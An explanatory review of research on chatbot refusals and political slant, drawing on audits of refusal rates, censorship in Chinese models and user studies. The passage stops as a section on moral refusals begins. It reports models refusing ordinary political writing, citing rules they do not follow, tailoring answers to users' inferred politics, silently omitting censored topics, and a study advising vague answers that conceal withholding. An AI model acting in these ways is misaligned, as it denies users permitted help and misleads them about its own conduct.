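# Do chatbot refusals and one-sided answers change what users think?

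## What would it mean for a chatbot to shape what its users find thinkable?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about politics, morality and history, among other things. The companies that build these chatbots limit what they will produce. A chatbot may decline to write an argument for excluding transgender women from women's sport, present both sides of a dispute without choosing one, or answer in full but favour one side. Critics worry that such responses change users' minds as well as irritating them. This worry involves several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

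### The argument

Caroline De Cock, a communications and policy consultant, made a strong version of the case in *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, published on the technology site Techdirt on 25 July 2025. She argues that a platform may have good reason to moderate social media posts for the sake of their audience, but that a conversation with a chatbot is private, more like trying out ideas on a friend or scribbling in a notebook. She counts that conversation as part of how a person thinks, so a company that restricts it restricts freedom of thought as well as freedom of speech. Such limits, she writes, "can shape what ideas are considered 'thinkable' in the first place".

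Her article has no data on users. Its evidence is about chatbots and comes from a report by Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) for The Future of Free Speech, a research group. They asked six chatbots for the main arguments behind statements on contested subjects, and for Facebook posts supporting or opposing those statements. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, and about 25 percent when the group repeated the test, according to an account on the site of FIRE, a US free-speech organisation. On some topics the chatbots wrote for one side and declined to write for the other, though Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt call this evidence anecdotal.

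Other writers supply two pieces that De Cock's argument needs. The first is a reason to treat a chatbot as part of someone's thinking. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) takes it from the extended-mind thesis in philosophy, which holds that a tool a person relies on constantly can form part of that person's cognition. If so, a company that changes the tool intervenes in that person's thinking, and people who never used it that way will not notice the loss. The paper leaves open which users, if any, depend on a chatbot that much. The second piece is scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a rulebook for its models called the Model Spec. A revision of it warns against the kind of avoidance which, "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life", as Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints* reports. The rulebook also describes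 refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. These lines show that OpenAI takes the danger seriously enough to write rules against it, but they don't measure the danger.

A person can also object to refusals without believing that they change anyone's mind. Étienne Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a chatbot refuses to answer a question, the user is still free to ask it but loses the answer. He compares this to a 1972 US Supreme Court case about the government's denial of a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel. The justices acknowledged that the denial limited the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him, and nobody had to show that his absence changed their opinions. That case concerned a government, however, and Brown also discusses the view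 that AI companies have speech rights of their own. De Cock's claim about the thinkable, by contrast, is a prediction about how refusals affect users' thinking, and it could be false even if every refusal wronged somebody.

### Terms

A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only replies that decline a request in order to keep to safety and ethical standards. Some refusals are a single line, while others give a reason, suggest an alternative or criticise the request.

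A non-committal answer discusses the question, often giving several sides, but takes no position. Some studies count such answers as refusals, and that choice can affect their totals more than anything else does. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which tested how far models steer advice towards their own opinions, posed public-policy questions as hypotheticals. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B reached no conclusion in 88 percent of its replies, compared with 3 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6. A study that counts these replies as refusals would put the two models at opposite ends of its ranking, while one that counts only declined requests might find them much alike. A model that reaches no conclusion can still have a leaning. When the researchers made Muse Glimmer pick a side, its positions were about as strong as those of most other models.

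Framing is the choice of which true facts, words and causes an answer includes and which it leaves out. Suppose a tenant asks what rent control does. One answer describes families who avoid a sudden rent increase and stay near their children's school. Another describes landlords who sell their properties and flats that never get built. Both answers could be true. An omission is a fact, an argument or a whole position that the framing leaves out, and it is hard to spot from inside the conversation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that references in a reply can make this worse, because they give users the impression that the system has already done the checking. A model has a built-in slant when its default answers lean one way and no user asked for it.

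The psychologist Edward Tolman brought the term cognitive map into use with a 1948 paper in which he argued that a rat exploring a maze forms an internal picture of its layout. Psychologists have since extended the term to a person's picture of their social and cultural surroundings, the sense EBSCO's *Cognitive maps* gives first. For a political question, the map is a person's picture of which positions exist, how they relate and which are acceptable to hold.

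The Overton window, in its looser modern sense, is the range of opinions that a public, rather than an individual, treats as acceptable at a given time. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, to explain why politicians champion only some of the policies open to them. For example, almost no American politician would abolish all government involvement in schooling or put every child in a federal school. The window can move, as it did with Prohibition, which was once national law and now has virtually no backers in office. Rebecca Brown writes on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that Overton advised think tanks to shift the window until "previously unthinkable" policies join the debate, which is close to De Cock's use of the word.

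Researchers have recently applied the term to models. *POW* (2025) maps the range of political views that models express when prompted to play someone with extreme opinions. This range describes the model, and a narrow range does not by itself narrow the public's window.

### Four things that could change

"Changing what people think" can refer to any of four outcomes, and each needs its own survey question. The questions below use rent control as an example.

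| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Attitude on the issue | How strongly do you support or oppose rent control? |
| Factual belief | Do cities with rent control build fewer new homes? |
| Positions and arguments the person knows | Name every policy you can think of for high rents, with the best argument for each. |
| Sense of what others accept | How many people in your town would think less of someone who opposed rent control? |

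A chatbot could change which options users consider, or which views they think are respectable, without changing their opinions or factual beliefs. For example, a tenant might ask what a city can do about high rents and get an answer that covers rent control and looser building rules but not public housing. The tenant's opinion of rent control may stay the same, and everything the tenant now believes may be true, but public housing is missing from the options the tenant considers. Another user might ask for the case against rent control and get a refusal. That user may already know that case and still believe it, yet conclude that respectable people don't say it.

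De Cock's "thinkable" covers the positions a person knows and the person's sense of what others accept, but most experiments measure only attitudes and factual beliefs. A large effect on attitudes would make her claim more plausible by showing that chatbots influence users, but it would not establish that anyone's range of options had shrunk. A null result on attitudes would not rule that out either. Research on refusals often measures something even less directly related to her claim. The user studies that *Longitudinal Monitoring* reviews found that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives, but this preference is not one of the four outcomes.

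### What has to hold

For a chatbot to shape what its users find thinkable, it must refuse or slant its answers, users must encounter this often enough to matter, they must absorb something from it, and the effect must last. Weak evidence for any one of these conditions weakens the whole case, even if the evidence for the others is strong.

A chatbot can acquire refusals and slants at several stages. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and reproduces the leanings of that writing. Kowatek, in *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT*, considers this a likelier source of Grok's political lean than deliberate programming. The company then has people compare or write replies, and trains the model to produce more of the kind they favour. If these raters reward caution on abortion, the model may become cautious on related subjects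 that nobody rated. Written company rules guide the raters. OpenAI intended its 2024 draft, *LLM Specification*, as a guide for the researchers and annotators who produce such training data. The current rules separate hard limits, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can change by asking, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. On contested politics, the default is to help users explore several perspectives instead of giving a single answer, according to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, which will naturally lead to non-committal answers. OpenAI acknowledges that training also sometimes teaches behaviour the rules do not call for. Once the model is in use, the company or a business customer can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. Separate filters can also block a request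 or a reply, regardless of what the model would have written. A user who receives a one-line refusal usually cannot tell which of these produced it.

A refusal rate from a test doesn't show how often people meet refusals in everyday use, because anyone studying refusals has to choose prompts likely to cause trouble, as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt did. To use invented figures, suppose a person asks a chatbot 1,000 questions in a year, 20 of them on contested politics, and it refuses a quarter of those 20. That person meets five political refusals a year, or one in every 200 questions. Any estimate of the effect in ordinary life has to convert the test rate in this way. Slant has to be counted separately, because it can run through every political answer the person gets without their noticing.

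Showing that users took something in is harder than showing that they were exposed to it. A user who meets a refusal knows that something is missing and can rephrase, try another chatbot or use a search engine. A reader replying to De Cock on Techdirt noted that people can also use a local or open-source model and adjust it as they please. These alternatives limit how much control refusals give. They help much less when an answer omits something, because the user has no cue to look for it. A refusal might still affect users indirectly, for instance if they take it as a hint about what is respectable.

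Whether a change in a user's views lasts depends on what they encounter afterwards. A survey straight after a conversation can detect a shift that disappears within a week, once the user has talked to friends and read the news. The Overton window moves only if many people shift in the same direction. According to the Mackinac Center, it moves mostly through slow changes in social norms, to which families, workplaces, churches and the media all contribute, so a chatbot would be one influence among many. Chatbots also don't all push users the same way. On policy questions, *Advising or Convincing?* found that Grok 4.6 pulled its advice towards its own view, three models (from OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba) mostly amplified the lean the user had expressed, and two usually gave no verdict. Amplifying each user's starting view would tend to push people's views further apart, which is a different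 harm from the one De Cock describes.

### How to read an effect size

The best evidence on influence comes from experiments with random assignment. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to get an even-handed chatbot answer about rent control and half to get one framed in favour of it. Everyone then rates their support for rent control from 1 to 5. Random assignment matters because people who choose a slanted chatbot in real life probably differed from other people beforehand. With 1,000 people in each randomly assigned group, age, income and prior opinion come out nearly equal, so a clear difference in the ratings must be due to the answers.

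Say that the group with the even-handed answer averages 3.0 and the other group 3.2. Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. Researchers divide the difference by the SD:

effect size = (3.2 − 3.0) / SD

If the standard deviation (SD) is 1, a shift of 0.2 points on a five-point scale is an effect of 0.2 SD. If people had agreed more closely at the outset, with an SD of 0.5, the same shift would be 0.4 SD. Measuring effects in SDs lets a reader compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point scale, where an SD of 25 would make 0.2 SD a shift of five points.

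An effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) is modest on average, but it could mean that one participant in five moved up a full standard deviation while the other four didn't change. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the slanted answer scores higher than about 58 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the answer had no effect. The estimate is more precise with a larger sample. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.09 SD either way. With 100 in each, it is about 0.28 SD, so the result would be compatible with no effect.

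In longer studies, participants do not always follow their assignment. The effect of assignment is the average difference in outcomes between everyone assigned to the chatbot and everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used the chatbot. If only half of the chatbot group ever opened it, an assignment effect of 0.2 SD implies an effect of about 0.4 SD among those who did, assuming that assignment alone did not affect the rest.

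Averages can also miss changes in what users find thinkable. If an answer drew supporters and opponents of rent control equally towards the middle, the mean would stay at 3.0 and the effect size would be zero, even though the spread of opinion had narrowed. Even a precise rating of rent control would not show that participants had never heard of public housing.

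## How often do chatbots refuse or slant political answers, and for whom?

How often chatbots refuse depends on what the user asks for. Many won't say which side of a moral dispute is right, but they usually describe the dispute. They are more willing to write political material such as a protest flyer, though some do so much more readily for certain countries than for others. Chinese models refuse many questions about Chinese politics that other models answer. Researchers report a refusal rate in each case, but users lose different things when a chatbot withholds a verdict, a flyer or facts.

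### Asking for an opinion

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how chatbots respond when asked for an opinion. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change and Nazism, plus pineapple on pizza as a no-stakes control.

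In most conversations, a scripted user first sent seven messages that revealed a randomly assigned identity. For abortion, there were five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, regardless of the system's replies. In other conversations, the user opened with the question.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, where it fell on a scale from 0 (abortion always illegal) to 10 (always legal). Both models were also among those tested, but the main results hold with either judge alone.

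GPT-5.5 took no position in 7 percent of its abortion answers. For the other five systems the figure was between 76 and 100 percent.

| System | No position on abortion | No position on Catalan independence | No position on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 35% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 75% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 96% | 0% |
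| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal whenever the system gives no view of its own, even if the answer carefully sets out both sides, so a high figure in this table does not mean that a system withheld information. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, took no position in any of its 900 abortion answers, but its first reply was typically a long account of the arguments on both sides. It resorted to saying that the question has no objective answer only when pressed. The refusal rate also does not measure how many sides such answers include.

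The rates also varied with the user's politics. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users (48 of 139) and in 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Some of its answers to strongly conservative users favoured legal abortion and others favoured restrictions. The script may explain part of the gap. Its strongly conservative user wants a ban with "no exceptions", and Claude argued for exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy or rape every time it replied to that statement. A chatbot that otherwise avoids taking sides on abortion may still take a position when a user's view would rule out life-saving treatment. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a general difference in how Claude treats conservatives. By contrast, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral declined slightly more often with conservative users.

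On climate change, Gemma took a position in nearly all its answers to people who accepted the science, but in 52 and 58 percent of those to the two groups of sceptics, so sceptics were less likely to hear it endorse the evidence. Grok always answered but softened its answers for sceptics. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics. It sided outright with sceptics in roughly a quarter of its answers to them. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

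In the pizza control, all six systems moved towards whichever view of pineapple the user had expressed, which shows that they can adapt to a user's opinions on a trivial topic. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is due to a policy rather than an inability to adapt, although the test cannot show whether a company chose that policy or training produced it by accident.

Two of every three answers behind these rates followed a demand for a straight reply, but many real users would stop after the first answer. Timoneda also accessed the commercial models through the companies' developer interfaces, so a company's own app, with its own system prompt, might behave differently.

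### Why an average can hide a slant

Researchers often summarise a chatbot's politics as an average position. Timoneda uses three kinds of system to show what an average can hide. Suppose half the users are liberal and half conservative, and a researcher scores each refusal as 5, the midpoint of the scale.

The first system declines to take a position with anyone, so every answer scores 5 and the average is 5. The second tells everyone that abortion should be legal with meaningful limits, a compromise that also scores 5. The third gives liberals an answer that scores 9 and conservatives an answer that scores 1:

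average = (9 + 1) / 2 = 5

The average accurately describes only the system that gives compromise answers. The system that declines to answer gives no position, and the one that splits its answers tells each half of its users what they already believe.

When DeepSeek took a position on abortion, its stance rose by 1.53 points with each of the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users, or about six points in total on a ten-point scale. When Timoneda included refusals and scored them as 5, the rise across all of DeepSeek's answers shrank to 0.36 points a step, or about 1.4 points in total. For GPT-5.5, which rarely refuses, the two figures are close (0.79 and 0.70 points a step).

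GPT-5.5 also had a built-in slant on abortion. With users who had revealed nothing, it averaged 6.79, above the range of 4 to 6 that Timoneda had preregistered as neutral. It averaged 8.40 with users at the liberal end and 4.82 with strong conservatives, who on average got a compromise. Grok's positions ranged from about 4 with strong liberals to almost 0 with strong conservatives, so even its liberal users tended to get a fairly restrictive answer.

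A chatbot can also show a political lean before users ask for its opinion. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored chatbots' replies while users were still describing their views. By the users' last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals, while Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both chatbots then declined about three quarters of the direct questions, so an audit that asked only those questions would have missed most of this difference.

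All these numbers can change with a software update. Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the test of Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 finally took a position, it moved towards both liberals and conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions look nearly the same, averaging 5.10 and 4.72.

### Asking for political writing

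When a chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer, a balanced discussion is not much of a substitute. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested requests of this kind for the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content decisions at Meta. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for flyers criticising, and limericks satirising, the leaders and governments of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or do not enforce them.

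The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of requests about the permissive ones. The averages cover large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
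| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Some models justified their refusals with rules that they did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, once saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise Xi Jinping, saying that it does not attack specific world leaders, but then wrote every flyer requested against Trump. As far as the Board could tell, no such rules exist, and it warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A user who believed the explanation would wrongly conclude that the chatbot treats all leaders alike.

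The Board suspects that the models are applying restrictive speech laws outside the countries that passed them, for example to demonstrators in Brisbane protesting against events in China, although it says it cannot determine the cause. But the flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that the user might hand out the flyer in Bangkok or Riyadh and face arrest. Many refusals did mention safety. The limerick prompt did not put anyone at a protest, and the models refused it less often overall. Restrictive speech laws also do not easily explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places.

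The models refused to give opinions at the same rate for both groups of countries. They declined 41 percent of the time when the Board demanded a yes or no on whether a leader had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. Like Timoneda, the Board counted a balanced answer without a verdict as a refusal here. The models nearly always refused requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities, with no significant gap between the two groups.

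When the models did give opinions, however, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to advise against protest in restrictive places. This advice seems to reflect concern about risk more than sympathy for autocrats. Of the 232 replies that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the equivalent replies for permissive places. Risk is a less plausible explanation for DeepSeek-V3.2's opinions about China's authorities, all 60 of which were favourable.

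The test is smaller than its 13,524 replies suggest, because they came from only seven prompt templates, and the 34 and 14 percent figures rest on just two. With four targets in each of ten places, those two templates yield 80 distinct requests, which the Board repeated across models. Using a statistical model, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) are between 2.75 and 27 times higher for restrictive places. This is good evidence that a gap exists, but the range is too wide to establish its size precisely. A different request, such as a letter to a newspaper, might give other results.

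### Asking about Chinese politics

Refusals affect users' knowledge most when users want a fact. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. Among the Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

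Pan and Xu also looked for other explanations. If Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious, they should refuse harmless questions at a similar rate, but the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the test that predated China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which forbid content that endangers national unity or undermines the socialist system. The timing is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

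Developers have since replaced the models in that study, but newer Chinese models still comply less often when a prompt criticizes China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, compared harmless prompts with China-critical ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless prompts and 18 percent of the China-critical ones. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 64 points for Moonshot's Kimi K3. For ten of the nineteen models, it fell by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical prompts (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent). These rates are not directly comparable with Pan and Xu's, because writing a political message is a different task from answering a factual question.

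Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, for example from Beijing and Shanghai to Washington and Atlanta. Models from China, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering supported the government. Researchers have found the same pattern in censorship of Chinese social media, which often leaves criticism up but removes calls to gather.

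The same experiments give a reason to distrust broad comparisons between countries. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for harmful political requests than for equally harmful non-political ones. But they tested only four models from each country, and about a quarter of the possible ways to reassign the labels "Chinese" and "American" produced a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, were left out. The finding about place names is much firmer because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

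These restrictions rarely come up in most everyday work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports on 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models each refused the same five questions, all about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own service, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. It answered all 20 through a third-party service, so a filter around the model, rather than the model itself, seems to have blocked them. Refusal rates therefore depend on the service as well as the model, and two people using the same model through different services may get different answers.

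### What an answer leaves out

Counting refusals can miss most of what a chatbot suppresses. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare its reasoning with its answer.

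Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72, or 11 percent, the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them, and some of these answers were plainly about something else. Counting only the error messages and blank replies would therefore miss six of every seven affected topics. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming.

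Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler omissions. They fed R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers about specific events often lacked words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact" that appeared in V3's version. On broader themes, R1 used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more often. These words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

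This part of the evidence is weaker because the most frequent missing words also included "comment", "dimension" and "core", which have little to do with politics. V3 may have copied the planning language in R1's reasoning, which would probably include the fact that the user wants a comment and a list of dimensions to cover, so some of the differences are probably stylistic. The 72 answers that dropped the topic are more convincing because they don't depend on this comparison.

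Pan and Xu report that a Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship in China, replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A user who didn't already know about the firewall could easily miss the omission. Some models invented facts instead. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

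### The language of the question

How often a chatbot refuses political questions can depend heavily on the language they are asked in. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, refused 90 percent of the questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English, according to Timoneda's summary of the results. Russian speakers could have found the information Bard withheld through Google's own search engine. Bard no longer exists in the form they tested, so these figures don't measure the current gap between languages.

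Yandex's Alice, a Russian chatbot, showed the reverse pattern. Euronews (2026) reports that in a test the Policy Genome published in January 2026, Alice refused to answer English questions about Russian propaganda claims, such as the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. In the Kyiv Independent, a researcher who ran a test with the same design writes that Alice refused 86 percent of the questions in English and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers. The test had only seven questions, so 86 percent is six of them.

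*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels and colleagues) covered 14 models and six languages and found that restrictions mostly fit the audience in the developer's home country. Bard's refusals in Russian and Alice's in English are exceptions. On questions about China, Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.

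The language of a question can slant a chatbot's answer. A study in *Nature*, described by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*, put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 percent for GPT-4o, both in older versions. The slant probably comes from training text. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, its answers became more favourable to Beijing in nearly 80 percent of cases. This slant can arise without a developer intending it, and users who read only one language can't compare answers across languages.

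### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec has sections headed "No topic is off limits" and "Don't have an agenda". Timoneda's results for GPT-5.5 fit the first heading well, since it almost never declined to take a position on abortion or Catalan independence. They fit the second less well, because it told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases but offered strong conservatives a compromise. This treats the two groups differently, even if nobody at OpenAI planned it. GPT-5.2 fits the first heading less well, since it refused nearly a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks, though it did so at the same rate for restrictive and permissive places.

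Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and reports a score of 94 percent on its own test. The test asks for opposing positions in paired prompts and checks whether Claude treats them equally. Claude can do well on it and still answer one group of users more often than another, because the test varies the request and not the person making it. OpenAI's evaluation has the same gap, since it uses about 500 prompts, each written in five versions with different political slants. According to Timoneda, neither company's published policy covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. The companies have therefore not clearly promised to avoid the unequal treatment that audits have found. The Oversight Board's finding on flyers is harder to reconcile with even-handedness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated a general rule against criticising leaders but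 applied it to only some of them.

xAI says that it aims to "maximize" users' control. Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer and limerick the Board requested, comes close to that. Grok 4.3 took no position in 85 percent of Timoneda's abortion answers, and the positions it did take favoured one side. Google has announced no comparable policy of even-handedness for Gemini, according to the Board. Urman and Makhortykh found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed, so its users could not have learned from the company which questions it would decline.

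## What does a refusal do to the person who receives it?

People dislike refusals, sometimes enough to prefer a false answer. But almost all the research on refusals measures how people rate them, and a user can resent a refusal without changing any opinion because of it.

### Refusals and false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared refusals with correct and false answers. They recruited 599 US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and showed each of them a chatbot's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question in advance, but the interface typed out each reply as if the chatbot were composing it.

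One group saw 18 answers, nine correct and nine false. Two other groups each saw two refusals among their 18 replies (11 percent), and another two each saw four (22 percent). At each rate, one group read only a sentence such as "I'm unable to answer that question", while the other also read that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Bare refusals averaged about 1.2. Correct answers satisfied people most, but false answers still did much better than refusals, even though participants rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than correct ones on a five-point scale. That gap is modest, and many participants probably believed some of the false answers, so the result doesn't show that people knowingly prefer false answers to refusals.

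Giving reasons for refusals helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, reasons raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The group that received two refusals with reasons was still slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than the group that met no refusals, averaging 3.21 compared with 3.38.

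Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals change how people judge a chatbot's other answers, for example by making the chatbot seem more careful or less competent. Participants rated the answers about equally accurate whether the system never, rarely or often refused. Their overall opinion of the system, which combined 13 ratings of qualities such as friendliness and reliability, did not differ significantly between groups either. However, people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. With only about 120 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences.

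These results may not apply to politics. Nahar and colleagues left out political, religious and other polarising questions, and their refusals gave lack of knowledge as the reason. If a chatbot says it can't find enough information about a medical question, the user has no reason to think the question was improper, but if it refuses to write an argument against immigration, the user might well think the request was.

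### The wording of a refusal

According to Nahar and colleagues, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (*As an AI language model, I cannot*, 2024) found that short refusals without a reason frustrated people more than informative ones, and seemed less useful and appropriate. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (*Let Them Down Easy!*, 2025) compared a wider range of replies. Their 480 participants each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840 query-response pairs. Participants played an assigned role, such as someone asking for classic jokes to compile a coffee-table book, or to offend people.

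The chatbot either answered in full or held back in one of four ways. It could refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, decline but offer something related, or give a partial answer. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague, and never states that it is withholding anything. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
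|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

People preferred partial answers to every kind of open refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend that developers use partial answers to keep chatbots both safe and pleasant to use, and note that the nine models they tested rarely gave them.

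The transparency ratings are a reason for caution about that advice. Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed about its decision on what to disclose. Partial answers conceal that decision entirely, yet they scored about as well as refusals that gave a reason. A partial answer may do little harm when someone asks how to break into a computer network, but on a contested political question it would hide an omission that a refusal would have made obvious. A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could unintentionally train it to give partial answers in place of refusals.

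Zheng and colleagues also found that the type of reply explained about 22 percent of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained almost none. They conclude that what chatbots do shapes what users believe chatbots should do. This resembles De Cock's argument that chatbots' limits shape what seems thinkable, but participants rated whether the chatbot's reply was appropriate, not whether the request was appropriate or whether a reasonable person could hold the view behind it. Participants were also acting out motives the researchers had given them, on subjects such as lighting fires without matches and hip-hop lyrics, so they had little personal stake in the reply.

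People in these studies responded much more favorably to non-committal answers than to refusals. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate chatbot replies on 20 political issues. One type of reply gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Replies that argued for the rater's own side scored only slightly higher, at 0.74 and 0.75. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, especially conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues did not test refusals, so their scores can't be compared directly with Zheng and colleagues'. Still, counting both-sides answers as refusals combines replies that users probably experience very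 differently.

### Refusals on moral grounds

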